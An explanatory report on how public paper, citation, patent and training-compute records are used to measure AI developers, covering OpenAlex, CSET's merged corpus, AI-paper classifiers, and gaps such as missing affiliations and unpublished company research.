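# Using public publication, patent and training-compute records to monitor AI developers

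## What publication, patent and compute records show about AI developers

Researchers and governments study artificial intelligence (AI) developers partly through public records: scientific papers, citations, patents, and estimates of the computation used to train AI models. Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications and citations, is much older than modern AI. Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, trace citation indexes back to 1963, when Eugene Garfield's Science Citation Index covered 613 journals. Systematic records of training computation are far more recent.

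Publication, patent and compute records help show which organisations shape AI research. Outsiders cannot enter a company's laboratories, but they can see who writes its papers, who cites them, what the company patents and roughly how large a model it trained. Governments use tables compiled from these records to compare countries or judge how concentrated the field has become.

### Four kinds of record

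A paper documents research that its authors decided to disclose. The AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), tracks these papers. Its latest chapter on the subject, *Research and Development* (2026), counts about 258,000 English-language AI publications in computer science for 2024. This count leaves out whatever companies keep to themselves, and it gives a landmark result the same weight as a paper that nobody reads.

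A citation shows that other authors used a paper, or at least noticed it. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), a study of research by companies, reports that AI papers with company authors receive about twice as many citations as those without. Citations take years to build up, which puts recent work at a disadvantage.

A patent is a legal right to stop others from using an invention within one country or region. It shows that an organisation thought the invention worth claiming, but not whether anyone has built it. Analysts often treat the citations a patent receives from later patents, called "forward citations", as a sign of influence. Stanford HAI does too, but warns that researchers have questioned the link between forward citations and technological impact, and that most citations are between patents from the same country.

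Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps that a developer's computers carry out while a model learns from data. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is one basic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, puts the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A machine performing a million billion operations every second would need roughly 16,000 years to do that many. Training compute shows the scale of a model and gives a rough indication of the money and chips used to train it, but it does not directly measure quality. Many of the figures are outside estimates because the developers published none, and larger runs may well exist without a public figure.

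Who leads depends heavily on which record one uses. The figures below, all from Stanford HAI, compare China and the United States. A "notable" model meets at least one of Epoch AI's criteria, such as a high citation count, state-of-the-art results, wide use, training cost or historical significance.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers in computer science, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
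| Citations to AI papers, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| AI patents granted, 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% |
| Forward citations to AI patents granted 2010–24 | 29.8% | 51.9% |
| Notable models, 2025 (number) | 30 | 50 |

The paper shares are less reliable than they appear because Stanford HAI could not assign a country to 39.3% of the 2024 papers, almost four times the gap between the two countries' shares.

The ranking of companies and universities also depends on the measure. Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and academia produced one, yet industry accounted for only 11.5% of the 2024 papers whose authors' sector was known. Stanford HAI credits industry with six of the 100 most-cited AI papers from 2024, down from 19 for 2022. The six must exclude joint papers with universities, since Google alone appears on seven. Secrecy probably explains part of the contrast. OpenAI, Anthropic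 and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. A company that publishes less will rank lower by number of papers even if it does as much research as before.

### Why analysts count companies

Academic and industrial AI research coexisted for decades before the balance shifted toward industry. The usual source on this shift is a 2023 *Science* article by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) presents on its website in MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*. Modern AI research needs computing power, large datasets and skilled people, and they argue that industry's dominance in all three gave it more influence over research output. In 2004, 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry; by 2020 almost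 70% did. Papers with at least one industry co-author rose from 22% of presentations at leading AI conferences in 2000 to 38% in 2020, and industry's share of the ten biggest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

The three worried more about the possible consequences of industry's share than about the share itself. If every leading model comes from a company with commercial motives, the public may have no alternative, and academics without comparable resources will struggle to audit what the companies build. The three wanted enough public computing power, data and talent for someone outside industry to check its models or build others, but they did not ask that universities do a fixed portion of the research.

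The 38% from Ahmed and his co-authors is compatible with Stanford HAI's 11.5%. Ahmed's team counted every paper with at least one industry author at a few selective conferences. Stanford HAI's figure covers AI publications in computer science generally, including journals and preprint repositories. Part of the difference comes from the counting rules, and part probably comes from where companies choose to publish.

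Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* notes that the US National Security Commission on AI had already raised this concern in 2021, when it concluded that consolidation of the AI industry threatened the country's technological competitiveness. *Who is leading in AI?* then compared individual firms and found US laboratories such as Google, OpenAI and Meta ahead on the main measures. Ranking companies requires much more accurate data than measuring industry as a whole, because crediting Google's work to Microsoft distorts the ranking but leaves the industry total unchanged.

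### Who collects the data, and who reuses it

Much of the published evidence comes from a handful of collections. The main one for papers is OpenAlex, a free and open catalogue of scholarly works, authors and institutions run by a nonprofit of the same name (called OurResearch until September 2025). Borrego and Urbano found 271.3 million works in it in November 2025, plus 192 million optional records of lower quality.

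OpenAlex was created because Microsoft closed Microsoft Academic Graph, a free and widely used catalogue that it filled with software that read the web pages indexed by its search engine, Bing. In May 2021, Microsoft Research's *Next Steps for Microsoft Academic* (2021) announced that new data and access to old releases would end after 31 December 2021, although anyone holding a copy could keep using it under licence. The company said it made the decision because the team could serve far more users in business and education, not because of running costs. In *OpenAlex*, Priem, Piwowar and Orr (2022) describe their catalogue as a drop-in replacement, launched on 1 January 2022 as the old one was retired.

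According to OpenAlex's *How it's built*, the replacement catalogue started from Microsoft's final open dataset. Priem and colleagues report that many older works came from that dataset, as did the data behind OpenAlex's first subject classifier. Some of Microsoft's choices therefore remain in the older records. The episode also showed that a major AI developer could shut off a standard source for studying AI developers. OpenAlex depends on grants, donations and paying subscribers, and Borrego and Urbano are unsure whether that funding will last in the long run.

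Other organisations build on the OpenAlex catalogue. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) adds its own language and subject labels to OpenAlex works. It releases them through the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a free platform launched in 2022 that also tracks countries' AI research, patents and investment. OECD.AI, the AI policy observatory of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, also takes AI papers from OpenAlex, as described in its methodological note, *OpenAlex*.

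Data on models and compute come from a separate source, Epoch AI, which was founded in 2021. It lists more than 3,200 machine-learning systems going back to 1950, and now also covers chips, data centres and company finances.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the ninth edition, draws on several of these sources. Its research chapter takes its data on notable models from Epoch AI. Data on papers and citations have come from OpenAlex since 2025, and patent data come from the European Patent Office's PATSTAT database.

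Two publications that agree may therefore be repeating one dataset. If OpenAlex lacks the affiliations for a company's papers, both OECD.AI and the AI Index will tend to undercount that company, and their agreement adds little confidence. Revisions to a shared dataset also change the figures in publications that use it. The April counts of 50 American and 30 Chinese models for 2025 come from a copy of Epoch AI's database dated 12 February 2026. By November, the web edition of Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) gave 59 and 35, probably because Epoch AI keeps adding recent and historical models. The United States still led, but a reader who compared one country's April count with the other's November count would get the gap badly wrong.

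### From raw record to ranking

Turning raw records into a ranking takes five steps: collecting, classifying, matching, crediting and comparing.

OpenAlex continuously collects publication records from publishers' registration agencies, repositories and other indexes. It merges records of the same work, so a preprint and its journal version should count once. Counts based on OpenAlex omit any paper missing from its catalogue.

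Next the analyst decides which works are about AI, usually by running software on their titles and abstracts. OECD.AI relies on OpenAlex's subject tags, while Stanford HAI runs its own classifier on OpenAlex records, so they get different sets of AI papers from the same catalogue.

Databases match each paper to an organisation using the affiliation string, the free text in which an author states an employer or institution. OpenAlex's *Raw affiliation strings* includes the example "Impactstory, Sanford, NC, USA". Another page gives "MIT, Boston, USA", which a human reader understands even though MIT is in Cambridge. Software has to link such text to one identifier, a task known as entity matching. The identifiers come from the Research Organization Registry (ROR), an open list that covers companies as well as universities, laboratories and government bodies. A permanent identifier lets a database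 keep track of organisations when they change their names, merge or split. *ROR release 2.7 and May 19th ROR Community Call* (French, 2026) reports a total of 125,848 records, including inactive and withdrawn ones.

The registry identifies organisations and their parent organisations. Working out which organisation an author meant is a separate task, and OpenAlex calls linking works to institutions the hard part. Analysts also have to decide how to treat subsidiaries. Stanford HAI's tables of notable models by organisation count DeepMind's work under Google, which is reasonable but means that DeepMind is not listed as a separate developer.

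Analysts then credit each paper to the organisations that match it. If authors from two companies write a paper together, each company can receive full credit, which favours firms that collaborate a lot, or half credit, which favours firms that mostly work alone. Finally, analysts compare organisations by adding up their credit over a period of years, perhaps adjusting citations for a paper's age, and ranking the totals. Patents go through similar steps, with an owner in place of an affiliation. Training compute is different because analysts often have to estimate it before they can compare it.

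Two rates describe how well a method classifies or matches. Precision is the share of its matches or labels that are correct. Recall is the share of the true cases that it finds. Suppose a company has 100 papers in a database, and a matching program assigns it 90, of which 72 really are its own. Precision is 72/90, or 80%. Recall is 72/100, or 72%. The total of 90 looks respectably close to the truth, although 18 of those papers belong to someone else and 28 of the company's own are missing. In general:

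$$\text{reported count} = \text{true count} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

For a ranking, the ratio of the two rates matters more than either rate alone. If the ratio is about the same for every company, the ranking order stays the same even when all the counts are wrong, but the order can change if the ratio varies. For example, if a rival also has 100 papers and the program reaches 95% on both rates for it, its count would be 100. It would rank ten papers ahead of the first company even though both have the same number of papers.

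Real gaps can be wider than that. Borrego and Urbano cite a 2024 check by Bordignon of École des Ponts, a French engineering school. OpenAlex had good recall, containing 93% of the school's output as listed in three other databases. But 24% of the papers returned by a search for the school belonged to other institutions, so precision was 76%. If both rates held for the same body of papers, the school's count would be about 22% too high.

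## How papers enter open databases, and which ones are missing

An analyst can credit a company with a paper only if the database holds the paper and the record names the company. Either condition can fail, and this happens more often for some organisations than for others.

### From publisher to OpenAlex

Most journal articles and many conference papers reach OpenAlex through Crossref, a nonprofit where publishers register their works. The publisher sends Crossref a record of the paper, including its title, authors and date, along with its DOI, a permanent identifier. Publishers don't have to include the authors' affiliations, and some leave them out. Crossref's *Participation reports* show the percentage of each publisher's records that have an affiliation for at least one contributor.

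Preprints enter OpenAlex through repositories such as arXiv, the main preprint server for AI. An author uploads the paper, and OpenAlex collects the repository's record. OpenAlex used to take most of its data from Crossref and other publisher sources and then add repository records. In November 2025 it switched to a rebuilt system called Walden. According to OpenAlex's *Data update (repository source attribution fix)*, Walden also creates catalogue entries directly from repository records, so an item can now be included even if no publisher has registered it.

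The rebuild changed what the catalogue contains. Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, compared works dated 2018 to 2024 in copies of OpenAlex from September 2025 and February 2026. Repository records rose from 7.1 million to 45.4 million, partly because Haupka included the optional lower-quality records. Journal records rose by about 1%. Conference records fell by 42%, from 1.33 million to 0.77 million, which matters for AI because researchers present much of their best work at conferences. The rebuild may have relabelled many of those papers instead of dropping them, since records with no source type grew by 4.7 million. Either way, an analyst who selects conference papers by their label would see a drop that did not occur in the research itself. Haupka advises stating which copy of OpenAlex a study used, with its date.

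Subject labels went missing too. In February, Augustyn (2026) reported in *Topics missing from many works in latest snapshot* that about 27% of documents had no topic, including more than 32 million articles. A topic search for AI papers will miss any that are among those articles, whoever wrote them. In April, OpenAlex said it had cleared a backlog of 17.9 million works awaiting topics.

### Merging five sources into one corpus

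CSET combines OpenAlex with other collections in its Merged Academic Corpus, which supplies the data for ETO's research tools and holds more than 280 million articles. ETO's *Documentation* lists five sources:

- OpenAlex
- The Lens, a commercial database that also tracks citations from patents to papers
- Semantic Scholar, a large open dataset with the full text of some papers
- arXiv
- Papers with Code, a free site for machine-learning papers and related resources

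Licences prevent CSET from releasing the corpus itself, so outsiders can examine it only through ETO's tools.

The same paper often appears in several of these sources, and CSET has to avoid counting it several times. Its software first strips accents, punctuation, numbers and spaces from titles and abstracts. It then treats two records as one article if any of these conditions holds:

- They share at least two of four fields: title, abstract, references and DOI.
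- They share one of those fields, and also the year or the authors' surnames.
- Their combined titles and abstracts are nearly identical, and the year is the same.

To test whether two texts are nearly identical, the software turns each into a short fingerprint called a simhash, designed so that similar texts get similar fingerprints. The texts pass if their fingerprints differ in at most two places.

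Suppose a team posts a preprint in December 2024 and presents the paper at a conference in July 2025. By then the team has rewritten the abstract and added references, and the conference version has its own DOI. The title and the authors' surnames still match, so the software merges the two records and gives the article the earlier year, 2024. If the team had also changed the title, the corpus would probably count the paper twice.

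The rule can also merge unrelated papers, because a shared title and year are enough for a match. CSET reduces this risk by excluding from matching any record whose title, abstract or DOI occurs more than ten times, which should catch generic titles such as "Editorial". It chose the rule after testing several versions on hand-checked pairs of records.

In 2025 CSET also removed Web of Science, a subscription database owned by Clarivate, to rely more on open data. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* reports that this removed roughly 7% of publications, relatively uniformly across regions and fields. If so, the loss has little effect on comparisons between countries. The announcement does not report whether the loss was also uniform across organisations, and a company with a few dozen papers a year could lose far more or far less than 7%. The same update introduced new software for identifying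 affiliations, which added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and lowered some counts by correcting errors. An older and a newer ETO figure may therefore differ even if the number of papers published did not change.

Meta, which ran Papers with Code, closed the site in July 2025, although ETO still lists it as a source. The corpus can keep the old records but will get no new ones. This probably changes paper counts only slightly, since most of the papers on the site were also on arXiv. The more serious loss is the site's links between papers, code and benchmark results, which arXiv never recorded in the same way.

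### Late papers, lost journals and the arXiv cap

ETO's rule of thumb is that data for the most recent two years may be materially incomplete. At the end of 2026, those are 2025 and 2026, the years readers most want to know about. One user gives figures for their university in *Questions on snapshot variance and ID drops*. In November 2025, OpenAlex listed 7,951 of the university's works from 2024. In May 2026, it listed 9,492, or 19% more. Late indexing probably explains part of the increase, and repairs to affiliation records in the same months may explain some of the rest.

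If papers from every country arrive equally late, the lag has little effect on a comparison within one year, but it does distort trends. The paper count for almost any organisation will drop in the last two years of a chart, so a recent fall is weak evidence that the organisation has published less.

The gap in Chinese publications is different because its direction is known. CSET's corpus undercounts Chinese institutions because ETO and many other organisations outside China can no longer get access to journals based there, which earlier versions of the corpus covered better. Nobody can work out the size of the undercount from the corpus itself. Language adds to the problem, since CSET's main AI classifier covers only articles with an English title or abstract, and the AI Index also counts English-language publications. There is a small error in the other direction. CSET may count some Chinese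 papers twice, because its duplicate removal works less well when a paper has a Chinese title in one source and an English title in another.

China's lead in the number of AI papers is probably larger than these databases show. The missing journals matter less for monitoring the best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, because they describe their main models in English.

Journals from countries other than China are also missing. *Opportunities and Limitations of OpenAlex Data in Representing Journals Published by Universities* looked for 60 university-published journals from ten countries and found 71.7% of them in OpenAlex. Leading AI companies seldom publish in such journals, so this gap affects publication counts for universities and countries more than company rankings.

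arXiv has the opposite problem, too many papers. On 1 October 2026 it limited each submitter to two papers a month. In its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv called the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Times Higher Education reported that submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, then a record.

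So the cap did not reduce the total in its first month, but it may still change whose papers appear and when. A large laboratory can probably divide its submissions among many co-authors, while a researcher who works alone has to wait. The doubling is a bigger problem for anyone counting papers, since an organisation's total can now rise simply because papers have become easier to write.

### Papers that name no employer

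A search by employer misses catalogued papers whose records lack author affiliations. OECD.AI reports that affiliations are available for about 51% of the AI publications in OpenAlex, but it seems to have carried that figure over from its previous database. An earlier methodological note, *OECD.AI data from partners*, gives the same 51% in almost the same sentence for Microsoft Academic Graph. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, repeats the figure as a fact about OpenAlex. Stanford HAI could not assign a country to 39.3% of 2024 papers, which is a better guide to current coverage, although it describes a different set of papers.

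How much the missing half matters depends on who wrote it. Let $c$ be the proportion of papers with a known affiliation, $s_k$ a country's share of those papers, and $s_u$ its share of the papers without one. The country's true share is

$$s = c\,s_k + (1-c)\,s_u$$

Suppose affiliations are known for 51% of papers ($c = 0.51$), and a country wrote 20% of those. If it also wrote 20% of the remaining papers, its true share is 20%, and the missing affiliations don't bias the estimate. If it wrote 10% of the remaining papers, its true share is 15.1%, and if it wrote 30%, its true share is 24.9%. A table based on known affiliations would show 20% in all three cases.

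Some blank affiliation fields are unavoidable. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, points out that a social science monograph may not state its author's affiliation. AI papers usually state it on the first page, but the information is lost before it reaches the database.

arXiv is one place where this happens. No open dataset of affiliations covered the whole of arXiv until February 2026, when COMET, a project to improve open research metadata, released one. Price (2026), in *Project Results From COMET*, quotes the team's announcement. To build the dataset, COMET (2026) converted the papers' PDFs to text, used a small language model to pick out each author and affiliation, and then looked up the affiliations in ROR. The result covers about 2.8 million papers up to December 2025 and 12.1 million pairs of author and affiliation, of which 75.8% have a ROR identifier. COMET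 left out about 10,000 works that were too long for the model. That is a tiny fraction of arXiv, but it could include some of the very long technical reports in which AI developers describe their models.

Publishers are another cause of missing affiliations. In a discussion titled *Works not affiliated to university* (Bleylevens, 2025), Kevin McCurley gave the example of a chapter in *Lecture Notes in Computer Science*, Springer's large series of conference proceedings. Springer's web page showed the authors' affiliations, but the Crossref record had none. Another participant, Gabor Schubert of Stockholm University, searched OpenAlex for about 48,000 publications from the university's own records. About 8,000 were in the catalogue but not linked to Stockholm. Roughly half of those had no affiliation data, and the other half had affiliations that OpenAlex had failed to match.

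#### The Walden loss, and whether OpenAlex has repaired it

The switch to Walden further reduced the share of OpenAlex articles linked to an institution. Jahn (2025), in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, checked about 13.5 million articles from 2018 to 2025 in the journals of 25 publishers. In the September 2025 copy of OpenAlex, 95% of articles from 2023 had an identified institution, but only 61% of those from 2025 did. In the first Walden copy, the figures were 84% and 54%. OpenAlex still had the papers and their author names, and had lost only the links to institutions.

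Affiliation coverage fell most for Elsevier's articles. Walden listed an institution for just 6.3% of those from 2025, whereas the September copy listed one for 94% of those from 2023. Jahn suggests two causes. One is that Elsevier does not send affiliations to Crossref, while Wiley, whose coverage stayed stable, does. The other is a fault within OpenAlex, which would explain why Walden had fewer affiliations than the September copy for the same Elsevier articles in every year.

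OECD.AI has attributed the drop in OpenAlex data for 2024 mostly to one-time changes and temporary breaks. Jahn's figures show the problem continuing into 2025, at least for affiliations.

The missing affiliations soon began to return. On 15 December 2025, Jahn looked up 500 of the Elsevier articles that had lacked affiliations and found that about a quarter now had them. That would put coverage of Elsevier's 2025 articles at roughly 30%, close to its September level but far below that of earlier years. OpenAlex later added 23.9 million affiliation strings missing from its lookup table, which restored institutions to about 20 million works, according to its *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026).

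This probably fixed much of the damage that Walden did to older records, but it is less clear whether it fixed Elsevier's recent articles. The lookup table matches affiliation strings to institutions, so adding entries helps when OpenAlex has a string but cannot identify it. Jahn found that for many of the Elsevier articles, the string was missing. OpenAlex did not break down the 20 million works by publisher or year, so for now it is safest to treat affiliation counts from 2024 onwards as incomplete.

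Missing affiliations affect AI rankings less than the 6.3% figure implies, because Jahn studied only journals covered by a Swedish library consortium's agreements with publishers. Many of the most influential AI papers appear at conferences or on arXiv. Where AI papers lack affiliations, this probably lowers universities' paper counts more than companies', because academics write most journal articles. An analyst who ignores papers without affiliations would then overstate industry's share.

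#### Who can correct the record

OpenAlex now lets institutions correct their own affiliations, and the changes usually appear within about a day. At launch, it offered this only to paying members, whose basic tier costs $5,000 a year. It also closed Works-Magnet, the earlier tool for submitting corrections. The early members it names include universities and a national statistics office. Members' paper counts should become more accurate than those of organisations that do not pay, and few AI companies have much reason to pay to correct theirs.

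Very long author lists cause a narrower problem. Fattori (2026) noted in *Affiliation loss in 100+ authors works* that OpenAlex's query service cuts off the list after 100 authors, although the full downloadable copy does not. The first 100 names are enough to identify a company that wrote a paper alone, but in a large collaboration, an organisation whose staff all come later in the list will be missing from the query results.

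References are also missing, and this bias has been easier to measure. *Widespread reference missingness disparities in open scholarly metadata* (2026) found more missing references in OpenAlex for articles from less prestigious institutions, lower-impact journals and poorer countries. Among articles from the Global South that were below the median for both prestige and journal impact, 57% had no references at all. Each missing reference lowers the citation count of the paper it should point to. If researchers tend to cite colleagues in their own country, poorer countries will look less influential in citation tables than they are.

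### Research that never becomes a paper

For AI developers, the most important gap is research that never enters the scholarly record. ETO warns that its corpus covers only public research and that it cannot know how much commercial or military work stays hidden.

Much company research is public but not formally published. A developer may announce a new model in a blog post and describe its tests in a system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks that the developer posts on its own website. Anyone can read the system card, but a PDF that is only on a company's website will usually have no entry in OpenAlex. If the company also uploads the document to arXiv, others can find, count and cite it like any other paper.

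Some AI companies publish little research. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), in *China Science Daily*, reports on a study of 317 AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion, by John Ioannidis of Stanford University and colleagues. The team looked for papers and preprints with a company researcher as first or corresponding author and found 2,077 in total. More than half of the companies had none, and together the unicorns accounted for about one in a thousand AI papers in 2025.

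The few that did publish could be very influential. OpenAI alone received almost 40% of the citations in the dataset, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more qualifying papers. A ranking by number of papers would badly understate OpenAI's importance.

The study makes the companies look less open than they are because it did not track blog posts or technical reports, and it left out papers on which company staff were neither first nor corresponding authors. It also covered only unicorns, which are privately held, so the figures exclude Google, Meta and Microsoft. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, argued that the place of publication matters less than whether a company releases enough code, data or model weights for others to check its results. That is a fair point about openness, but it does not help someone measure a company's research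 from a database of papers.

Companies have commercial reasons not to publish. 许's article cites Nur Ahmed's point that a drug company can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, whereas an AI company often gains little from disclosure. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta gave the example of Google's 2017 paper on the architecture behind today's large language models. Google patented parts of the technology, but nobody paid Google to use them.

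#### Are leading laboratories publishing less?

AI developers are probably publishing less of their research, though paper counts alone cannot prove it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which covers generative AI research from 2020 to March 2025, found some evidence of a broad decline in public research between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep drop at Google DeepMind. The study counted 2024 papers so early in 2025 that databases may not yet have indexed them all, which could create a false decline. This lag should affect other laboratories too, however, so it does not easily explain why DeepMind's drop was steeper. The study cites reporting that DeepMind may have held back research for competitive reasons.

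News reports and transparency scores also provide evidence that some research goes unpublished. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported in early 2024 that leading AI firms were asking employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing research. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on how much they disclose about their models, gave Meta a score 23 points lower than the year before. Meta had described Llama 3 in a long paper but released no technical report for Llama 4, so a database of papers has no equivalent entry for the newer model.

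*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns that governments may find it increasingly hard to track gains in AI capabilities, because companies now operate the leading AI supercomputers and are often less public about their research. The resulting gap in the records understates the output of the companies with the most to protect. Many of these are American, so US companies could publish fewer papers even as their technical strength grows.

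Recent work on cryptography shows that the public record can include some of a company's findings on a subject and omit others. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers, with results that an unreleased Claude model had found. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had also found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the Chinese outlet 字母榜's *OA联手，挡得住AI这只“灰犀牛”吗？* (2026), the companies had reported these weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They considered the findings serious enough to bring forward their own move to new cryptography by years, to the first half of 2027. Anthropic's four papers can be indexed, counted and cited, but the restricted findings add nothing to either company's publication count.

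## How a paper is classified as AI research

Databases mostly sort research into traditional disciplines such as biology or computer science, but AI research spans several of them. ETO's *New features* explains that there is no universally accepted way to identify AI articles. An expert could sort a few dozen papers by reading them, but not hundreds of millions, so the number of papers counted as AI research depends on the software used to classify them.

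In *Identifying AI Research*, Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023) compared four methods of classifying papers as AI research, using the same 72.6 million papers published since 2010 in CSET's corpus. Between them, the methods flagged about five million papers as AI, but all four agreed on only about 595,000. They also tested each method on papers from 13 leading AI conferences and on arXiv papers with expert subject tags.

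| Method | Papers flagged | Share with a Chinese affiliation | Recall, conferences | Precision, arXiv | Recall, arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 2.5 million | 44% | 50% | 79% | 62% |
| Field labels | 2.7 million | 41% | 44% | 80% | 64% |
| Classifier trained on arXiv tags | 2.7 million | 38% | 81% | 89% | 87% |
| Citation clusters | 1.7 million | 35% | 76% | 89% | 72% |

Citation clusters are groups of papers linked by citations. CSET counts a whole cluster as AI if most of its papers look like AI.

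Field labels and the arXiv classifier identified almost the same number of AI papers, but only 56% of the papers were the same. The US share was 13–14% under every method, while China's varied by nine percentage points, probably partly because the keyword list included Chinese terms and the classifier works only on English text.

### Keyword lists

The simplest method is to search titles and abstracts for a list of terms. *Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research* (Liu, Shapira and Yue, 2021) compared four such searches of Web of Science journal articles from 2010 to May 2020. The single phrase "artificial intelligence" returned 13,310 articles. A longer list from another team returned 57,993 but missed more than two-thirds of the articles the single phrase found. The paper's own search, which added Web of Science's category for AI journals, returned 337,174. A list from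 the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) returned 532,314, forty times as many as the single phrase.

Much of the WIPO total came from three general terms: "logistic regression", "hidden Markov model" and "fuzzy logic". These matched 195,477 articles, only about 2% of which were in the AI journal category. Many were in medicine and public health, where researchers routinely use logistic regression in work they wouldn't call AI. Even "AI" is a poor search term, because it also stands for artificial insemination and avian influenza.

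To choose their terms, Liu and colleagues started from a core list of ten and gave every other candidate a "hit ratio":

$$\text{hit ratio} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|B|}$$

Here $B$ is the set of articles containing the candidate term and $A$ is the set that the core list finds. They accepted terms scoring at least 70% and rejected those scoring 30% or less. For each term in between, they read 25 random abstracts that the core list had missed and generally kept the term if more than half were about AI.

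The procedure is easy to repeat, but the cut-offs have odd effects. "Computer vision", which most researchers would call a branch of AI, scored 28.7%, so the team rejected it without reading any abstracts. About 8,100 articles contained that term but no core term. Some of them will still have been included because of their journal category or another term.

Keyword lists also go out of date. CSET's 104 English terms date from 2019 and 2020 and include neither "transformer" nor "language model". A new paper on large language models will match only if it also uses an older term, such as "natural language processing".

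A more recent comparison, *Comparing Retrieval Strategies to Capture Interdisciplinary Scientific Research* (2025), covers the narrower subject of research combining neuroscience with computer science. Keyword searches again returned the most articles and picked up more of the recent ones.

### Field labels

OECD.AI uses OpenAlex's subject labels and counts a paper as AI if it has the label "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". A paper on computer vision, speech recognition or natural language processing counts only if it also has one of those two labels. OECD.AI calls the results conservative. Hung, who uses the same rule, accepts that a broader definition would include more applied work.

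The number of papers the rule leaves out is hard to estimate, but Schoeberl and colleagues tested a similar rule. CSET had rebuilt the labelling system of Microsoft Academic Graph, from which OpenAlex also grew. The software converts a paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents their meaning. It does the same for Wikipedia text about each field, then scores the paper for each field by how close the two embeddings are. Schoeberl and colleagues counted a paper as AI if artificial intelligence or machine learning was among its three highest-scoring subfields. That rule found only 44% of the papers from leading AI conferences. It could easily miss a vision paper whose top three subfields were computer vision, pattern recognition and computer graphics.

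OECD.AI also has a separate series based on Scopus, a citation database owned by the publisher Elsevier. According to *Elsevier (Scopus) data*, that series uses keywords to find more than two million AI publications. Anyone quoting an OECD.AI figure therefore needs to say which series it came from.

### Classifiers trained on arXiv tags

CSET's main method is to train a classifier on arXiv's subject tags, which authors choose when they upload a paper and arXiv's editors correct. CSET counts six of the computer science tags as AI: artificial intelligence, computation and language, computer vision, machine learning, multiagent systems, and robotics. It further trained SPECTER, a language model pretrained on scientific text, to predict from a paper's title and abstract whether it has one of those tags. It then used the trained model to classify papers from outside arXiv.

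CSET has separate classifiers for computer vision, language and robotics. ETO labels a paper as AI if any of these classifiers flags it. A paper labelled only as computer vision therefore counts as AI research under CSET's method, but not under OECD.AI's.

This classifier did best in Schoeberl's tests, although the conference result overstates its performance because many of those papers were in its training data. But some of its apparent misses look correct. One was a 2013 web conference paper on Silk Road, an anonymous online marketplace.

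Precision is probably below 89% outside arXiv, because AI papers are rarer there than in the test set, where they made up about 16% of the 234,353 papers. The published rates imply that the classifier wrongly flags about 2% of papers that are not about AI. If it made errors at the same rates in a collection of 100,000 papers, of which 3,000 were about AI, it would correctly flag 2,610 papers and wrongly flag about 1,960, so precision would fall to 57%.

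The real figure is probably a good deal higher. Most non-AI papers on arXiv are in mathematics, physics or other parts of computer science, and these are easier to mistake for AI papers than nursing papers are. Schoeberl and colleagues could not measure precision across the whole corpus because it has no expert labels to check against.

CSET's Emerging Technology Overlay, a free set of labels for OpenAlex, marks each work as true, false or blank for AI and for narrower subjects such as robotics, AI safety and chips (ETO). Blank means CSET did not run the classifier, for instance because the work has no English title or abstract. The version CSET (2025) posted in October omits blank values, so an analyst could easily mistake the missing values for "false" and undercount papers from countries that publish in other languages.

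### Prompting a language model

To identify research on large language models (LLMs) and on chip design and fabrication, CSET uses a general-purpose model instead of training its own. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) describes the two prompts used with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In response to the first, the model summarizes the paper's motivation, problem and methods in one sentence, based on the title and abstract. In response to the second, it decides from that summary whether the paper is relevant to LLM development, to chips or to neither.

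The main advantage is that people have to label far fewer papers by hand. The results were also good, at least on the samples that the team checked:

| Topic | Papers flagged | Precision | Recall | Implied true total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM development | 58,764 | 88% | 100% | about 51,700 |
| Chip design and fabrication | 1,198,381 | 86% | 73% | about 1.41 million |

The last column is the number of papers flagged, multiplied by precision and divided by recall. At these rates, the raw count overstates LLM research by about 14% and understates chip research by about 15%. Recall for LLM papers is unlikely to be 100% in practice, because CSET prompts the model only about papers that its AI classifier has already flagged, which leaves out any LLM paper the classifier missed.

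### Finding AI safety papers

AI safety papers are harder to classify, because the field is young and has no authoritative list of papers to check against. ETO wrote its own definition, which covers robustness, badly specified goals, unwanted bias, explainability and value alignment. Someone who uses "AI safety" to mean only preventing catastrophes would count far fewer papers.

ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 papers and labelled each one as relevant to AI safety or not. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of the same papers to test how stable the definition was, and the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time. That is only moderate agreement, since labels assigned by coin toss would agree half the time.

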